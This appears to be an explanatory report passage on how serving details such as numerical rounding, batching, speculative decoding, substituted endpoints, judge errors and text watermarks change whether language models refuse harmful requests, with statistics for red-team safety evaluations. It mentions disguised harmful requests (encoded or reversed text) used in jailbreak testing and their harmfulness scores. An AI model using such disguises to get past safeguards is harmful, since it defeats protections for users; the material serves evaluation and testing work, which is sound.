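Yuan and colleagues give an example from two runs of the same greedy test. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. In the other, "have" had 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent. The model therefore picked a different word in each run and continued from different text after that.

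The number format determines how often such ties occur. Many servers use bfloat16 (BF16), a 16-bit format that keeps two or three decimal digits. A logit near 20 can take values only in steps of 0.125, so tokens with slightly different scores can tie. Another 16-bit format, FP16, keeps about one more digit, and the 32-bit format FP32 keeps about seven. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared BF16 with FP16 on the same hardware. Across six models with up to 7 billion parameters, between 49 and 100 percent of greedy replies differed. When TinyLlama, a small model, answered 100 maths questions, 59 pairs of replies diverged, and in 30 of them the top two tokens were exactly tied in BF16.

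Different text often leads to the same result. On a coding test, another small model produced identical text in the two formats only 26.2 percent of the time, but the two programs either both passed or both failed in 97.6 percent of cases. Maths answers were less stable. Qwen2.5-3B changed between right and wrong on 19 percent of questions in one benchmark, and overall scores can hide most of these changes.

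Hardware also affects a model's replies. Yuan and colleagues ran four models on two types of graphics chip, with two or four chips at a time and three batch sizes. On AIME 2024, a competition maths benchmark, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations, or about three of the benchmark's 30 questions. On a set of 500 questions, the same model's accuracy varied by only about 1 point, although over 90 percent of its replies diverged at some point. When the model ran in 32-bit precision (FP32), 2.2 percent of replies diverged.

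Longer outputs give rise to more near-ties between candidate tokens, which is one reason reasoning models vary so much. These models may also be harder to test for safety with a single greedy run. But Yuan et al. and Du et al. measured only accuracy, length and agreement between texts, so their results don't establish that a reasoning model that refuses on one chip will comply on another.

### How often does rounding change a refusal?

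The most direct evidence comes from *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026). Kadadekar sent models the same prompts in different batch sizes under greedy decoding, and paired the safety prompts with ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions. Without that comparison, a tester could mistake general instability for a weakness specific to refusals.

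Three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters produced 31,410 scored replies. Automated labels changed on 0.51 percent of safety prompts and 0.14 percent of ordinary ones. Kadadekar read 63 of the suspicious cases and found that only 17 were real changes in behaviour. In most of the rest, the model had refused in different words and the scoring program had misclassified the refusal. The corrected rate was about 0.16 percent.

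In a larger comparison of 15 models, rates ranged from zero to 2.39 percent, and safety prompts were no less stable overall than ordinary ones. Of the 240 changes with a clear direction, 159 went from compliance to refusal and 81 went the other way. A further experiment tested whether the other requests in the batch mattered. It found no overall effect, though it could have missed one smaller than 4.7 percentage points. Changes were rare, but 28 of the 31 went toward unsafe replies. Because the two experiments found changes in opposite directions, it is hard to predict whether batching will make a new model more or less safe. The best warning sign was how often the text changed at all, which a tester can measure without a safety judge.

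To check the cause, Kadadekar took 55 prompts whose labels had changed and ran them again on vLLM. The labels of 22 changed with the standard software, but none changed with software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. The text also stayed identical with that software.

These rates are far below the 7.8 percent of requests that changed label at temperature zero in Larsen's study, but that figure covers five replies per request and includes the judge's mistakes. Kadadekar's 0.16 percent rests on only one person's reading of 63 cases. The 15-model comparison used automated scoring, so its higher figures may also include scoring errors. For now, batching looks like a small risk for most refusals, though the evidence doesn't cover very large models or random sampling.

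Rounding errors should matter less under sampling than under greedy decoding. If rounding adds 0.01 to the logit of "Sorry" at temperature 1, the chance of a refusal rises from 88.1 to 88.2 percent. Under greedy decoding, an even smaller error can move that chance from 0 to 100 percent if two tokens are tied. Rounding therefore matters most when a tester relies on one greedy reply or has to reproduce an incident word for word.

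### What repeatable serving costs

Thinking Machines made all 1,000 Feynman replies identical by fixing the order of additions. In a separate speed test, the standard vLLM server finished 1,000 short replies in 26 seconds. The repeatable version took 55 seconds at first and 42 after an improvement to one component. vLLM now offers an optional repeatable mode, and its *batch invariance* page lists support for some NVIDIA, AMD and Intel chips. The slowdown can be larger in training. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* reports that reinforcement learning ran 2.4 times slower when the training and serving software had to produce results identical to the last bit.

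Du and colleagues propose a partial fix that needs less computation. When the top two logits are nearly tied, their method recalculates only the model's last step in FP32. On one type of chip, this raised the share of identical replies by 22 to 36 percentage points and added less than 4 percent to the running time. The benefit vanished at batch sizes of eight or more, so the method does little for a busy service.

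Thinking Machines notes that results can still change with the hardware or the software version even when the order is fixed for every batch size. A red team that needs to replay a failure exactly will have to record both, along with the prompt and the seed.

### When speculative decoding keeps the odds

Large models are slow partly because they produce one token at a time. Speculative decoding speeds them up by using a small "draft" model to predict the next several tokens. The large model then checks them all in one pass, which is faster than generating them one by one. So two models with different safety training take part in every reply.

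The standard checking rule nevertheless preserves the large model's probabilities exactly. Let p(x) be the large model's probability for token x and q(x) the draft model's. The engine accepts a guess with probability

min(1, p(x) / q(x))

If it rejects the guess, it draws a replacement from the tokens that the draft model proposed too rarely, in proportion to p(x) − q(x).

Suppose the large model gives "Sorry" 88 percent and "Sure" 12 percent, while a poorly trained draft model gives them 60 and 40. The engine accepts "Sorry" whenever the draft model proposes it, which produces 60 percent of replies. It accepts "Sure" with probability 0.12 / 0.40 = 0.3, which produces another 12 percent. In the remaining 28 percent of cases, it rejects "Sure" and chooses "Sorry", because that is the only word the draft model proposed too rarely. The totals are 88 percent "Sorry" and 12 percent "Sure", the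 same as without the draft model. A poor draft model therefore slows generation but doesn't make the replies less safe.

When speculative decoding is used with greedy decoding, the engine accepts a guessed token only if it matches the large model's top token. The reply should then be the same as without speculative decoding, except where checking several tokens together changes the rounding and flips a near-tie. Under sampling, speculative decoding keeps the same probabilities but may change an individual reply, because the engine uses its random numbers differently. A fixed seed therefore doesn't help compare a run with speculative decoding to one without it.

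Some engines loosen the acceptance rule to gain speed. Suppose an engine accepts any guess to which the large model assigns a probability of at least 10 percent. "Sure" then passes every time the draft model proposes it, and its share rises from 12 to 40 percent. The draft model's weaker safety training now affects the product's responses. The odds can also shift if the engine's check omits the temperature, a format constraint or a watermark. In all these cases, a tester who runs the large model alone will get the wrong refusal rate, even with identical weights and settings.

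*LLM-42* (2026) uses the same draft-and-check idea to make replies repeatable. The server generates tokens the usual fast way, then checks them using a fixed order of calculation and replaces any that don't match. Only requests that must be exactly repeatable need the extra work, so an operator could reserve it for audits and incident investigations.

### A production failure that evaluations missed

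Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs that the company found after users complained in August and early September 2025 that its Claude chatbot's answers had got worse. Anthropic runs its Claude models on three kinds of chip, made by Amazon, Nvidia and Google. Two of the bugs were in how its servers picked tokens on Google's chips, known as TPUs.

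The simpler bug began on August 25, when a change meant to speed up the servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of a reply, and some got obvious errors in code. The bug affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2, when Anthropic reversed the change.

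The other bug came from mixed numerical precision. Anthropic's software computed token probabilities in BF16, but the compiler, which translates code for the chip, moved some steps to 32-bit arithmetic to save time. Two steps could then identify different tokens as the most likely, and the most likely token sometimes disappeared from the list of candidates. Anthropic noticed this in December 2024 at temperature zero and added a workaround. In late August 2025, its engineers rewrote the sampling code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause.

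The workaround had also been hiding a bug in approximate top-k, a routine that finds the most likely tokens quickly by accepting small inaccuracies. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the routine returned completely wrong results. The bug's appearance could also depend on which operations ran before or after the routine, and even on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change for that model on September 4, about ten days after the problem began. It reversed the change for Opus 3 on September 12, after reports that fitted the pattern. It also did so for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, though it couldn't reproduce the bug there. Anthropic then switched to an exact top-k routine, which was slightly slower.

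The third bug, in routing, sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer conversations, starting on August 5. It affected 0.8 percent of requests at first. After a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic, the share reached 16 percent in the worst hour, on August 31.

Anthropic had run benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and had released changes to small groups first, but these didn't reveal the problem. Anthropic says one reason is that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a wrong token mid-answer may not lower a benchmark score. It also cites noisy evaluations, symptoms that differed between platforms, and privacy rules that limited engineers' access to the conversations in which users had seen the faults. Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and continuous quality evaluations on its production systems.

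The two token-selection bugs did not affect Claude on other companies' platforms. An outside tester using the models through Amazon's service could have run a sound evaluation that week and still missed the faults on Anthropic's own service.

Anthropic describes lower answer quality and gives no figures on refusals, so the case isn't evidence that Claude became less safe. But the mechanism could affect safety. In the burglary example, a routine that drops the most likely token removes "Sorry" and leaves only "Sure", and models rarely go on to refuse after opening that way.

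### Does the endpoint serve the expected model?

Testers often reach a model through an endpoint, a web address that accepts prompts and returns replies. Several companies may offer endpoints for the same open model, each with its own engine and hardware. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that develops Kimi, began receiving reports of strange benchmark scores after it released K2 Thinking. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant share of these cases to misused decoding settings. Moonshot responded by fixing the temperature at 1.0 and top-p at 0.95 for thinking mode on its own service. It then found widespread differences between its service and other companies'.

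Its Kimi Vendor Verifier tests an endpoint in six steps. It first checks that the service enforces the required settings, and stops if it doesn't. It then runs two tests of image handling, long maths problems that can reveal memory bugs or damage from compression, a test of tool calls, and a full coding task. The sequence took about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each.

The tool-call step replays a fixed set of conversations. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* page, it compares when the model calls a tool, and what the call contains, with the official service's behaviour. In results from November 2025, Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* counted 1,958 tool calls from Moonshot's official service and 1,703 from Fireworks, another host. Every call from both was in the correct format, so a check of format alone would have missed that Fireworks made 13 percent fewer calls.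 These are tests of accuracy, but a safety test of an agent could also be misleading, because an agent that makes fewer calls has fewer chances to make a harmful one.

A tester can also compare replies without deciding whether they are right. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect replies to the same prompts from an endpoint and from a trusted copy of the model, then ask whether both sets could have come from the same source. Their measure of distance is

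distance = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2 E[k(a, b)]

where a and a′ are replies from the trusted copy, b and b′ are replies from the endpoint, E means the average over many pairs, and k counts the positions at which two replies have the same character. If the sources are identical, pairs from different sources match as often as pairs from the same source, and the distance is zero apart from chance.

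Suppose every reply is one word, and the trusted copy returns "Sorry" 88 percent of the time and the endpoint 73 percent, as at temperatures 1 and 2 in the burglary example. Two replies from the copy match 79 percent of the time, two from the endpoint match 61 percent of the time, and one from each match 67 percent of the time. The distance is about 0.045. To judge whether a distance this large could arise by chance, the tester repeats the calculation on pairs of samples that both come from the trusted copy.

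In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints for Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Some endpoints differed from the published model as much as a different model would. The test doesn't identify whether the cause is compression, a watermark, a decoding error or another model. A difference in wording may also have no effect on safety. The market has changed since, so the count is weak evidence about today's providers.

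*AgentProv* (2026) audits agents by examining which tools they choose. Many services return only the tool call and discard the accompanying text, so there is little text to compare. Some also add their own system prompt, which changes the wording even when the model is correct. In tests with such added prompts, *AgentProv* wrongly flagged 7 percent of the services that were running the correct model, compared with 67 percent for Model Equality Testing. *AgentProv* detected every substitution across 630 pairs of models.

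Some of those false positives might still be useful warnings for a safety tester. An added system prompt can change what a model refuses even when the weights are correct, and an audit designed to ignore such prompts will pass the endpoint despite that change.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied unofficial resellers that offer access to commercial models in countries where the developers don't sell it. They found 17 such services in use across 187 academic papers and audited three in detail. Their fingerprinting tool sends chosen questions and compares the replies with those of known models. At 11 of the 24 endpoints, the replies matched a different model from the one advertised. For example, some requests for GPT-5 got replies resembling those of a much smaller open model. Such a match is strong evidence of a swap but not proof, since the tool was wrong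 about 4 percent of the time in a controlled trial.

Zhang and colleagues also sent harmful requests disguised in several ways, and had another model score the replies from 0 to 1 for harmfulness. Testing through a reseller sometimes overstated the official service's score and sometimes understated it. On encoded requests, GPT-5-mini scored 0.04 through one reseller and 0.02 through the official service, though both scores are very low. On requests with the characters in each sentence reversed, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 0.67 through all three resellers and 0.90 through the official service.

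The fingerprinting tool had identified Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly at all three. Its accuracy on medical exam questions was also lower there, at about 37 percent compared with 84 percent through the official service. A red team that relied on the identity check would have attributed the lower harmfulness score to Gemini itself and underestimated the risk of the official product.

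## How can testers tell a real safety change from sampling noise?

A model might refuse 85 percent of harmful prompts in a test and 79 percent on the production service. The two systems may really differ, or the gap may be chance, since either could answer differently if asked again. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats such tests as experiments and sets out the statistics they need. Its main recommendations include sending both systems the same prompts and comparing the results prompt by prompt.

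### Comparing outcomes one prompt at a time

In this hypothetical example, a tester sends 200 harmful prompts to both a test configuration and the production configuration, and labels each reply as refusal or compliance.

| | Production refuses | Production complies | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test refuses | 146 | 24 | 170 |
| Test complies | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Total | 158 | 42 | 200 |

Between the test and production, the model's response changes from refusal to compliance on 24 of 200 prompts and from compliance to refusal on 12. Churn is therefore (24 + 12)/200, or 18 percent, and the net shift toward compliance is (24 − 12)/200, or 6 percentage points.

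If the two configurations had the same overall refusal rate, the 36 changed prompts should split about evenly. McNemar's test, which a statistician of that name published in 1947, measures how far the split departs from that. With b prompts changing in one direction and c in the other,

McNemar's statistic = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (24 − 12)² / 36 = 4.0

A statistic at least this large would arise by chance about 4.6 percent of the time (p ≈ 0.046), just under the usual 5 percent threshold. That figure is approximate, but *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses an exact version of the test, which checks only whether the second configuration is worse. Here, the exact p-value is the chance of getting at least 24 heads in 36 fair coin tosses, which is 3.3 percent. A tester who would have reported a change in either direction has to double that to 6.5 percent,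 which is above the threshold. The example is therefore weak evidence of a change, and someone who compared production with 20 configurations identical to it would expect about one result this strong by chance.

Pairing still helps because some prompts are easy to refuse and others are borderline for both configurations, and comparing each prompt with itself removes much of that variation. If the tester had treated the two runs as separate samples of prompts, the p-value would have been about 0.12. Even so, a paired test with 200 prompts and 18 percent churn would miss a true six-point shift about half the time. Detecting it 80 percent of the time would take about 390 prompts.

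### A stable average can hide many changed answers

Much of the evidence on churn comes from compressed models. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found that compression usually changed benchmark accuracy by no more than 2 percent, but could change 5 percent or more of the answers.

In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) collected 1,707 public comparisons between a compressed model and its original. The median churn was 12 percent, and the median net change in accuracy was 2.2 points. The two models had identical scores in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. In the most extreme case, 34 of 198 questions went from right to wrong and another 34 went from wrong to right.

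These studies measure correct answers rather than refusals. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) is more relevant to safety because it tests compressed reward models, which score other models' replies during training. Compression changed up to 13 percent of the reward models' decisions on adversarial items but only a few percent on easy chat. Low average churn across a mixed set of prompts may therefore poorly predict churn on the hard ones.

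### How much do two identical runs differ?

Churn also occurs when the configuration hasn't changed. If a model refuses a prompt with probability r, two independent replies to it get different labels with probability 2r(1 − r). At r = 0.9 that is 18 percent, as much as in the invented example. The tester therefore needs to measure the baseline churn between two runs of the same configuration with different seeds.

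*Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of compressed decision models, measures a similar "noise floor" by rerunning the uncompressed model with other batch sizes and row orders. When Kübler and colleagues ran the same command twice on Llama 3.1 8B, 1.3 percent of the scores changed. Changing the engine or the type or number of chips raised that share to 2.4 to 2.8 percent. On one benchmark, sampling at a temperature of only 0.3 changed about 20 percent of scores from run to run.

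Both configurations need their own baseline, because a higher temperature raises churn by itself. If a prompt's refusal probability is r in the test and s in production, and the replies are independent, then

expected churn between configurations − average of the two baselines = (r − s)²

with both sides averaged over the prompts. Say that two test runs differ on 14 percent of the 200 prompts and two production runs on 20 percent. The average baseline is 17 percent, and the churn of 18 percent exceeds it by only one point. With 200 prompts, each churn figure has a standard error of nearly three points, so this excess could easily be noise.

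Excess churn can reveal changes that McNemar's test misses. In the earlier example of ten requests at two temperatures, the expected net shift was zero, so McNemar's test had nothing to detect. But churn between the temperatures was 32 percent. Baseline churn was 0 percent at the low temperature, where every outcome was fixed, and 32 percent at the higher one, for an average of 16 percent. The excess of 16 points shows that the refusal probabilities of individual requests changed a lot.

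Churn, the share of scores that change, doesn't show whether a model got worse. Kübler and colleagues tested two ways of storing parts of Llama 3.1 8B in 8 bits. One changed 8.7 percent of scores with no detectable loss of accuracy, while the other changed 9.0 percent and lowered accuracy by a statistically significant 0.8 points.

### Why sharing a seed doesn't isolate a sampler change

Giving both configurations the same seed can keep sampling noise out of the comparison only if both turn random numbers into tokens in the same way.

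At temperature 1, the first token of the reply to the burglary request is "Sorry" with a probability of 88 percent and "Sure" with a probability of 12 percent. One engine lists "Sorry" first and picks it when its random number is below 0.88. Another lists "Sure" first and picks it when the number is below 0.12. If both engines draw 0.05, the first picks "Sorry" and the second picks "Sure". With a shared seed, they disagree on 24 percent of draws, although their refusal rates are identical. They would disagree 21 percent of the time with separate seeds, and would never disagree with a shared seed and the same token order.

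Engines can also use different sampling methods. The Gumbel-max method adds a separate random number to the log probability of every candidate token and picks the highest total, so it uses many random numbers where the method above uses one. Once two replies differ by a token, the model computes the next probabilities from different text, so the same random number may pick a different token in each reply.

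A shared seed can help testers compare models that use the same sampler and vocabulary. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) found that sharing random numbers between such models cut the samples needed for a benchmark comparison by up to 75 percent when the models were similar, such as a model and its compressed copy. Sharing changes which replies are paired but not how often each model gives them, so the expected net shift stays the same. Churn, however, can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to safety.

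*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls fixing the seed brittle because it works only on the exact same model. Watermarks can complicate this further. Anthropic's watermark for Claude changes the source of the randomness that picks words, so an ordinary seed doesn't hold that randomness fixed, and testers have to vary the watermark key as well.

### Several replies to each prompt

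More replies per prompt reduce sampling noise. With several replies from each configuration, the tester calculates both refusal rates for every prompt and takes the difference, dᵢ. The net shift is the average of these differences over n prompts, and its uncertainty is

standard error = standard deviation of dᵢ / √n

Extra replies reduce the randomness in each dᵢ but not the variation between prompts. In Miller's example, success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Two replies per question cut the variance of the average score by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of replies can cut it by more than two-thirds.

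Wang compared many pairs of models and found that sampling noise usually exceeds the variation between questions at temperatures of 0.7 to 1. On a coding benchmark with 164 questions, two models typically had to differ by 11 points for an unpaired test to detect a significant difference. Pairing lowered this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging over many replies lowered it to 2 to 4. Wang's data all come from tests of correctness, so the gain may differ for refusals.

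Treating ten replies to each of 200 prompts as 2,000 independent observations will usually make the standard error too small. The same problem arises when prompts come in clusters, such as several wordings of one request. Miller found that accounting for clusters made the standard error up to three times larger on a reading test with many questions per passage. If the 200 invented prompts were 40 requests in five wordings each, and the changes for different wordings of the same request had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the six-point shift would rise from about 3 points to 5. The shift would no longer be statistically significant.

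Lowering the temperature also reduces sampling noise, but Miller advises against it unless the tester wants to study the model at that lower temperature. In one of Miller's examples, a model answers true-or-false questions correctly 67 percent of the time at temperature 1 and 75 percent of the time under greedy decoding. The greedy score is less random, but it overstates the model's accuracy at temperature 1.

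Taking the majority label for each prompt also discards information. A prompt with three refusals and two harmful replies would count as a refusal, while the raw counts would still show the harmful replies. *The Instability of Safety* uses majority labels when it estimates how many samples a test needs.

### Errors by the judge

The statistics so far treat every label as correct. Suppose an automated judge detects 90 percent of compliant replies and wrongly flags 30 percent of refusals. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses these error rates to illustrate how a judge biases a score. The flagged share is

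measured rate = true rate × 0.9 + (1 − true rate) × 0.3

True compliance rates of 15 and 21 percent would appear as 39 and 42.6 percent, shrinking the gap from 6 points to 3.6. A tester who knows the error rates can calculate the true rate from the observed one.

This correction can fail if the judge makes different errors on the two configurations. For example, a higher temperature might produce garbled replies, or a format constraint might make refusals look unusual. If the judge wrongly flagged only 20 percent of production's refusals, production's measured rate would be 34.7 percent, making it look safer than the test configuration despite complying more often. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) finds that using one set of error rates for both models in a comparison can reverse the direction of the measured difference, with high apparent confidence. Testers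 therefore need human-labelled replies from both configurations.

Real judges can be much worse than this one. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested judges on 596 replies that people had labelled. Three general-purpose models caught between 6 and 65 percent of the harmful replies. A specialised classifier caught 97 percent, but about one in six of its flags was wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) audited judges on replies to adversarial attacks and found them on average only slightly better than chance. A rise in measured attack success may therefore mean only that the attack produces more harmless replies that the judge flags as harmful.

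Judges can also add churn by labelling identical replies differently. In *The Instability of Safety*, the judge did this for 3.6 percent of the pairs of identical replies from Qwen 2.5. Testers can remove this churn by labelling each distinct reply to a prompt once and reusing the label. In the invented example, a person could also read all 36 pairs whose labels changed. Some of the 164 unchanged pairs need checking too, because a judge that misses the same harmful answer twice will record no change.

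### What zero failures can rule out

If the true failure rate is p, the chance that a safety test finds no failures in n tries is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent and solving for p gives the highest failure rate still plausible at 95 percent confidence. It is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 tries without a failure, the rate could still be about 1 percent.

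Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this reasoning to AdvBench, a benchmark of 520 harmful prompts. A result with no failures still allows a failure rate of 0.57 percent. That result is about 14 times as likely if the true rate is 0.5 percent as if it is 1 percent, so it is strong evidence for the lower rate over the higher one. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at one failure in 2,000 as at one in 1,000. A benchmark of this size can therefore give good evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones.

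The tries also have to be independent and resemble the use the claim covers. Three hundred replies to one prompt can limit the estimate of that prompt's failure rate, but they are little evidence about other prompts. Missed failures raise the limit. If the judge catches 65 percent of harmful replies and flags none in 300 tries, the failure rate could still be as high as 1.5 percent. If it catches only 6 percent, the rate could be as high as about 17 percent.

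### Testing whether two configurations are close enough

Testers can't use a nonsignificant McNemar's test to show that their setup is a fair substitute for production, because a small enough test will fail to detect almost any difference. If 19 of the 200 invented prompts had turned to compliance and 17 to refusal, the p-value would be about 0.74, but the 90 percent confidence interval for the net shift would run from about 4 percentage points safer to 6 points less safe.

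Equivalence testing starts with a margin, the largest difference that the tester is prepared to ignore. The tester sets it before seeing the results and claims equivalence only if the whole 90 percent interval lies inside it. For an 80 percent chance of success when the true net shift is zero, the test needs about

n = 8.6 × churn / margin²

independent prompts with one reply from each configuration. With churn of 18 percent and a margin of 2 points, that is about 3,900 prompts. A tester who only needs to show that production is no more than 2 points worse can replace 8.6 with 6.2, which gives about 2,800. Singh's tables use 6.2 for equivalence in both directions. That gives about a 60 percent chance of success, not the stated 80, so the sample sizes in those tables are too small.

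Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, and none was based on a numerical margin set in advance. In about 71 percent of the 1,707 public comparisons, the data were not enough to show either a difference or equivalence within 2 points.

A difference can also be statistically significant and still lie within the margin. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on safety benchmarks, both directly and inside scaffolds, which are programs that organise a model's work into steps. One scaffold lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points, which was significant but within the 2-point margin Gringras had registered beforehand. But averages can hide large changes in individual models. Under another scaffold, scores on a benchmark of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) fell by 16.8 points for Claude Opus 4.6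 and rose by 18.8 for Llama 4.

The margin also has to suit the failure rate. A margin of two percentage points may be reasonable when a model complies with 20 percent of harmful prompts, but if it complies with 1 percent, the same margin would allow the rate to triple. A tester would need about 4,900 prompts to show that production is no more than half a percentage point worse at that lower rate, with churn of 2 percent.

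## How does a text watermark choose words?

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of tokens that anyone with the secret key can detect. The decoding software creates the pattern by letting the key influence each choice, including the first word of a refusal. A product with a watermark can therefore behave differently from the same model tested without one. A watermark can also make a model's replies to the same prompt more alike, which matters for tests that repeat a prompt.

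### Adding a bonus to favoured tokens

One family of watermarks raises the logits of certain tokens. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known version, which John Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in 2023. Before each token, the software feeds the key and the last few tokens, known as the context, into a pseudorandom function, whose output looks random but is always the same for the same input. The software uses this output to sort the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, usually half and half, and adds a fixed bonus to the logit of every green token. A detector with the key can rebuild the green lists and check whether a text contains more green tokens than chance would produce.

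Suppose a model opens its reply to a borderline request with "Sorry" 70 percent of the time and "Sure" 30 percent of the time. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of watermark with a bonus of 2. If both words are green or both are red, their probabilities don't change. If only "Sorry" is green, its probability rises to 95 percent. If only "Sure" is green, the probability of "Sorry" falls to 24 percent. The four combinations are equally likely, so the average probability of "Sorry" over keys is about 65 percent, lower than the original 70 because a probability of 70 percent can fall further than it can rise.

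Researchers call such a watermark distortionary because it changes the model's probabilities even on average over all keys. Some green-list methods avoid this. DiPmark, for example, shuffles the vocabulary before applying its bias, so the bias averages out. Another variant, Unigram, uses the same green list in every context, which makes the watermark harder to remove by editing. If "Sure" is green under Unigram's key, it gets the bonus in every reply until the operator changes the key.

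### Replacing the random numbers

The other main approach leaves the model's probabilities alone and changes where the random numbers come from. Scott Aaronson and Hendrik Kirchner proposed the standard version in 2023, based on the Gumbel-max method that some engines already use for ordinary sampling. An ordinary engine generates new random numbers for each draw. The watermark instead computes a number R between 0 and 1 for every candidate token from the key and the context, and picks the token with the highest value of

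R^(1/p)

where p is the model's probability for that token. If "Sorry" gets an R of 0.5 and "Sure" gets 0.8, the values are 0.37 and 0.48, so the reply opens with "Sure". A detector recomputes R for each token in a text and checks whether the values are unusually high.

Over all possible keys, "Sorry" is chosen exactly 70 percent of the time. But the numbers are fixed for any one key and context, so this model would open with "Sure" every time anyone sent the request. The same prompt always produces the same reply, at any temperature.

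The fixed numbers can also trap a model in a loop. If a phrase recurs, the software reuses the numbers it used after that phrase the first time and tends to pick the same next word. Sander and colleagues had a model write 5,000 solutions to maths problems under each of several watermarks, then discarded those that were wrong, unfinished or repetitive. They kept about 40 percent of the solutions with the Gumbel-max watermark, compared with 48 percent without a watermark. Looping is a likely reason for the difference, but these percentages don't separate repetition from the other faults.

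### SynthID-Text step by step

SynthID-Text, which Sumanth Dathathri and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2024, also computes pseudorandom values from the key and the context. But it uses them to adjust the probabilities and then draws the token at random, so the same prompt can still produce different replies. Google uses SynthID-Text in its Gemini models.

According to Google's *SynthID* guide, the watermark runs as a logits processor after top-k and top-p, so it can't bring back a token they have discarded. If "Sorry" is the only token left, the watermark has no effect on the opening.

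The software combines the context, by default the last four tokens, with the key to give every remaining token a score of 0 or 1 in each of several layers. The key is a list of secret numbers, one per layer, and Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* (2024) recommends 20 to 30 of them. In each layer, a token is equally likely to score 0 or 1. Omidi, Dong and Wang (2026), in *On Google's SynthID-Text LLM Watermarking System*, proved that even odds are the best choice for detection.

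The software then uses the scores to run a knockout tournament. It draws candidate tokens from the model's probabilities, so likely tokens often appear more than once, and pairs them off. In the first layer, the candidate with the higher score wins each pair, with ties broken at random. The winners are paired again in the second layer under a new set of scores, and this repeats with new scores in each layer until one token remains. Because winners tend to have high scores, a detector that recomputes the scores of a long text will find more 1s than expected by chance.

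A 30-layer tournament would need more than a billion candidates for every token. The software instead adjusts the probabilities once per layer and makes a single draw at the end, which gives the same odds. *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (2025) distinguishes SynthID by this final random draw from the two other schemes it examines, which always pick the same token for the same key and context.

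The last step prevents repetition. If the context has already occurred in the reply, the software skips the watermark and samples the next token normally.

### The rule for one layer

With one layer and two candidates, a token x with model probability p(x) and score g(x) gets the new probability

p′(x) = p(x) [1 + g(x) − Σ p(y) g(y)]

where the sum runs over all tokens y and equals the total probability of the tokens that scored 1. The rule follows from the contest. Token x wins whenever both candidates are x. When x meets a different token y, it wins with probability (1 + g(x) − g(y)) / 2, which is 1 if only x scored 1, one half if the scores are equal, and 0 if only y scored 1. Adding up the cases gives the formula.

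For the borderline request, there are four equally likely pairs of scores.

| Score of "Sorry" | Score of "Sure" | Probability of "Sorry" | Probability of "Sure" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Average | | 0.70 | 0.30 |

In the third row, the total probability of tokens that scored 1 is 0.7, so "Sorry" gets 0.7 × (1 + 1 − 0.7) = 0.91. Unlike the green-list bonus, the rule raises and lowers the probability of "Sorry" by the same amount, 0.21, and the average stays at 0.70.

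With two tokens, that amount is p(1 − p), so the effect is largest when both are equally likely. One layer can shift a refusal probability of 0.5 by 25 percentage points, but it can shift a probability of 0.99 by only about one point. Predictable text is therefore hard to watermark, and Google warns that the watermark is less effective on factual responses.

The second layer applies the same rule to the output of the first. If "Sorry" has probability r after the first layer, the second leaves it at r half the time, lowers it to r² a quarter of the time, and raises it to 1 − (1 − r)² a quarter of the time. After two layers, the probability of "Sorry" ranges from 0.24 to 0.99, depending on the key, but still averages 0.70.

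Adding layers pushes the probability of "Sorry" under any one key towards 0 or 1. After 30 layers, the model opens this reply with "Sorry" almost every time under roughly 70 percent of keys, and with "Sure" almost every time under most of the others. Feng and colleagues restate the SynthID paper's general result that each layer concentrates the probabilities further on average, and that later layers add less to the watermark than earlier ones.

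The average over keys also limits how far a watermark can weaken a firm refusal. If a model opens with "Sure" only 1 percent of the time, at most 2 percent of keys can raise that to 50 percent or more, since otherwise the average would exceed 1 percent.

### What "non-distortionary" promises

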